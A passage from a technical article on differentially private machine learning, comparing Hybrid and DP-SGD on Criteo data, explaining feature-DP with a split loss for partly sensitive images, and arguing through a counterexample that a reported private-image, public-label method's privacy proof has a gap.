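|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

At ε = 3, these figures correspond to an AUC of 83.3% for Hybrid and 82.4% for DP-SGD, compared with 84.1% without privacy. Randomized response stops improving at around 10.5% because its model doesn't use the sensitive features, and a larger privacy budget can't make up for their absence.

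Hybrid's gain over DP-SGD depends heavily on how long DP-SGD trains. On another Criteo dataset, Chua and colleagues at first allowed DP-SGD at most three epochs, and at ε = 3 the increase was 20.1% for DP-SGD and 9.0% for Hybrid. With 64 epochs, the increases were 7.9% and 6.4%, so most of the original gap arose because DP-SGD had not trained long enough. At ε = 1, DP-SGD did better than Hybrid after the longer training, with an increase of 9.7% against 12.9%.

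Chua and colleagues also had to choose the sensitive columns arbitrarily, because Criteo doesn't disclose what the columns mean. The benefit in a real system will depend on how much the known features can predict by themselves.

### A public version of each image

Sometimes only part of an image is sensitive. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a model that generates pictures of cars and must not reproduce real licence plates. Blurring every plate in the training data would teach the model to draw blurred plates, while DP-SGD would add enough noise to hide the entire car.

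Their guarantee, feature-DP, uses a function Ψ that returns the public part of an example, such as the picture with its plate blurred. In the substitution version, neighbouring datasets differ in one example, whose public part must be the same in both. Label DP is the special case in which Ψ returns all the features but not the label.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that this limits guesses about the private part as strongly as full DP does. If an attacker could guess a plate with probability b before seeing the model, they can guess it with probability at most e^ε·b + δ afterwards. For a one-in-a-million guess at ε = 8, this limit is about 0.3%.

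Feature-DP doesn't limit membership inference, though. A very unusual car can identify its owner even if nobody can read the plate. The public part also usually comes from an automatic detector, and any plate the detector misses gets no protection.

To train with feature-DP, Mahloujifar and colleagues add and subtract a second loss l′ that uses only the public part:

l(x) = [ l(x) − l′(Ψ(x)) ] + l′(Ψ(x)).

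Only the difference between the full gradient and the blurred picture's gradient needs clipping and noise. If the blurred picture predicts most of the full gradient, this difference is small, so a small clipping norm is enough and the noise is small too. The difference and the public gradient are computed on separate random batches. If they shared a batch, the public gradient, which has no noise, could reveal which examples were in it, and the privacy benefit of random batches would be lost.

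They tested this on an image generator for animal faces, treating a blurred copy of each training picture as public. At ε = 8, the FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, fell from 286.7 with ordinary DP to 101.9. This is a large improvement, but good generators without privacy score far below 100. Some of the gain must come from learning from thousands of blurred animal faces without noise, so a generator trained on those alone would be a useful comparison.

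Splitting the loss doesn't always help. On a Criteo dataset, the best results came from training on the public features first, then running a few steps of ordinary DP-SGD. There was little to gain, because the private features alone gave 74% accuracy and all the features together gave 75%.

*Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) combines the split and the projection. Its method for locating people's joints in pictures adds noise only to the private gradient, then projects the noisy gradient onto a small subspace.

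### Hiding the images but not the labels

In the opposite case, the labels are public and the images are private. Based on the gradient formula, this should reduce accuracy nearly as much as full DP, because a known label fixes e_y, but a different image can still change J(x) and π(x) in any direction. DP-SGD already protects the images at its stated ε, so its best accuracy without public data at ε = 1, about 73%, is a reasonable reference for this case.

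The 83.0% that Rao and colleagues reported in July 2026 is ten points higher. It came from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the Adam optimizer raised it to 86.78%. For each image in a batch, their algorithm does the following:

1. The network calculates the class probabilities π(x).
2. The program draws a noisy list of probabilities π̃ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters rπ(x) + α, where r and α set the amount of noise.
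3. It computes the loss −log π̃_y from the public label y, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.

It then averages the gradients over the batch and takes an ordinary step.

The gap in the proof is that it treats step 3 as post-processing of the noisy lists. By the chain rule, the gradient is J(x)ᵀa, where a is the derivative of the noisy loss with respect to the class scores. The program can't calculate J(x) from the noisy list, because it depends on the values inside the network, which come from the original image.

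Even the vector a contains information from before the noise was added. Rao and colleagues' formula for its average is (π(x) − e_y) times a scale factor, where π(x) is the original list of probabilities.

This can go badly wrong with the linear layer. Suppose a hospital trains such a model on scans that are completely black in one corner, except for one scan with a bright mark there. The gradient for a corner pixel's weights is *a* times the pixel's value, so it is zero for every scan except the marked one. With Rao and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, each scan has a 0.5% chance of entering each of 20,000 batches, so the marked scan will enter about 100 of them.

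Anyone who knows the starting weights can then check whether the corner's weights have changed. The weights almost certainly changed if the marked scan was in the data, and can't have changed otherwise. DP would require a probability of almost 1 to be at most e^ε · 0 + 10⁻⁵, which is impossible for any finite ε.

The experiments used a deeper network whose convolutional layers apply the same weights across the whole picture, so an attacker would find the same information harder to extract. The counterexample disproves the claim that the proof holds for every network with this kind of output, but it doesn't measure how much the network in the experiments leaks.

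The amount of noise is another sign that the information must be getting through another way. At ε = 1 the experiments used r = 0.235 and α = 3. When the network gives "frog" a probability of 100% for a picture, the noisy list gives "frog" an average of 10.7% and every other class 9.9%. Training on only such lists and the public labels would teach the network almost nothing about what frogs look like, so it could not reach 83%.

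The experiments also used batch normalization. This makes each image affect the probabilities of all the other images in its batch, but the proof covers only its effect on its own probabilities.

An earlier method by Monir and Ghinita, which Rao and colleagues use as their main comparison, reached 78.4% at ε = 4 with private images and public labels. It adds Gaussian noise to a layer near the end of the network and clips each example's gradient. Anyone relying on that result would first need to check that the noise also protects the gradients of the earlier layers.

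The same post-processing argument holds for label DP because the image is public, so J(x) contains nothing private. With private images, clipping each complete gradient and adding noise to the sum would fix the proof, but that procedure is DP-SGD.
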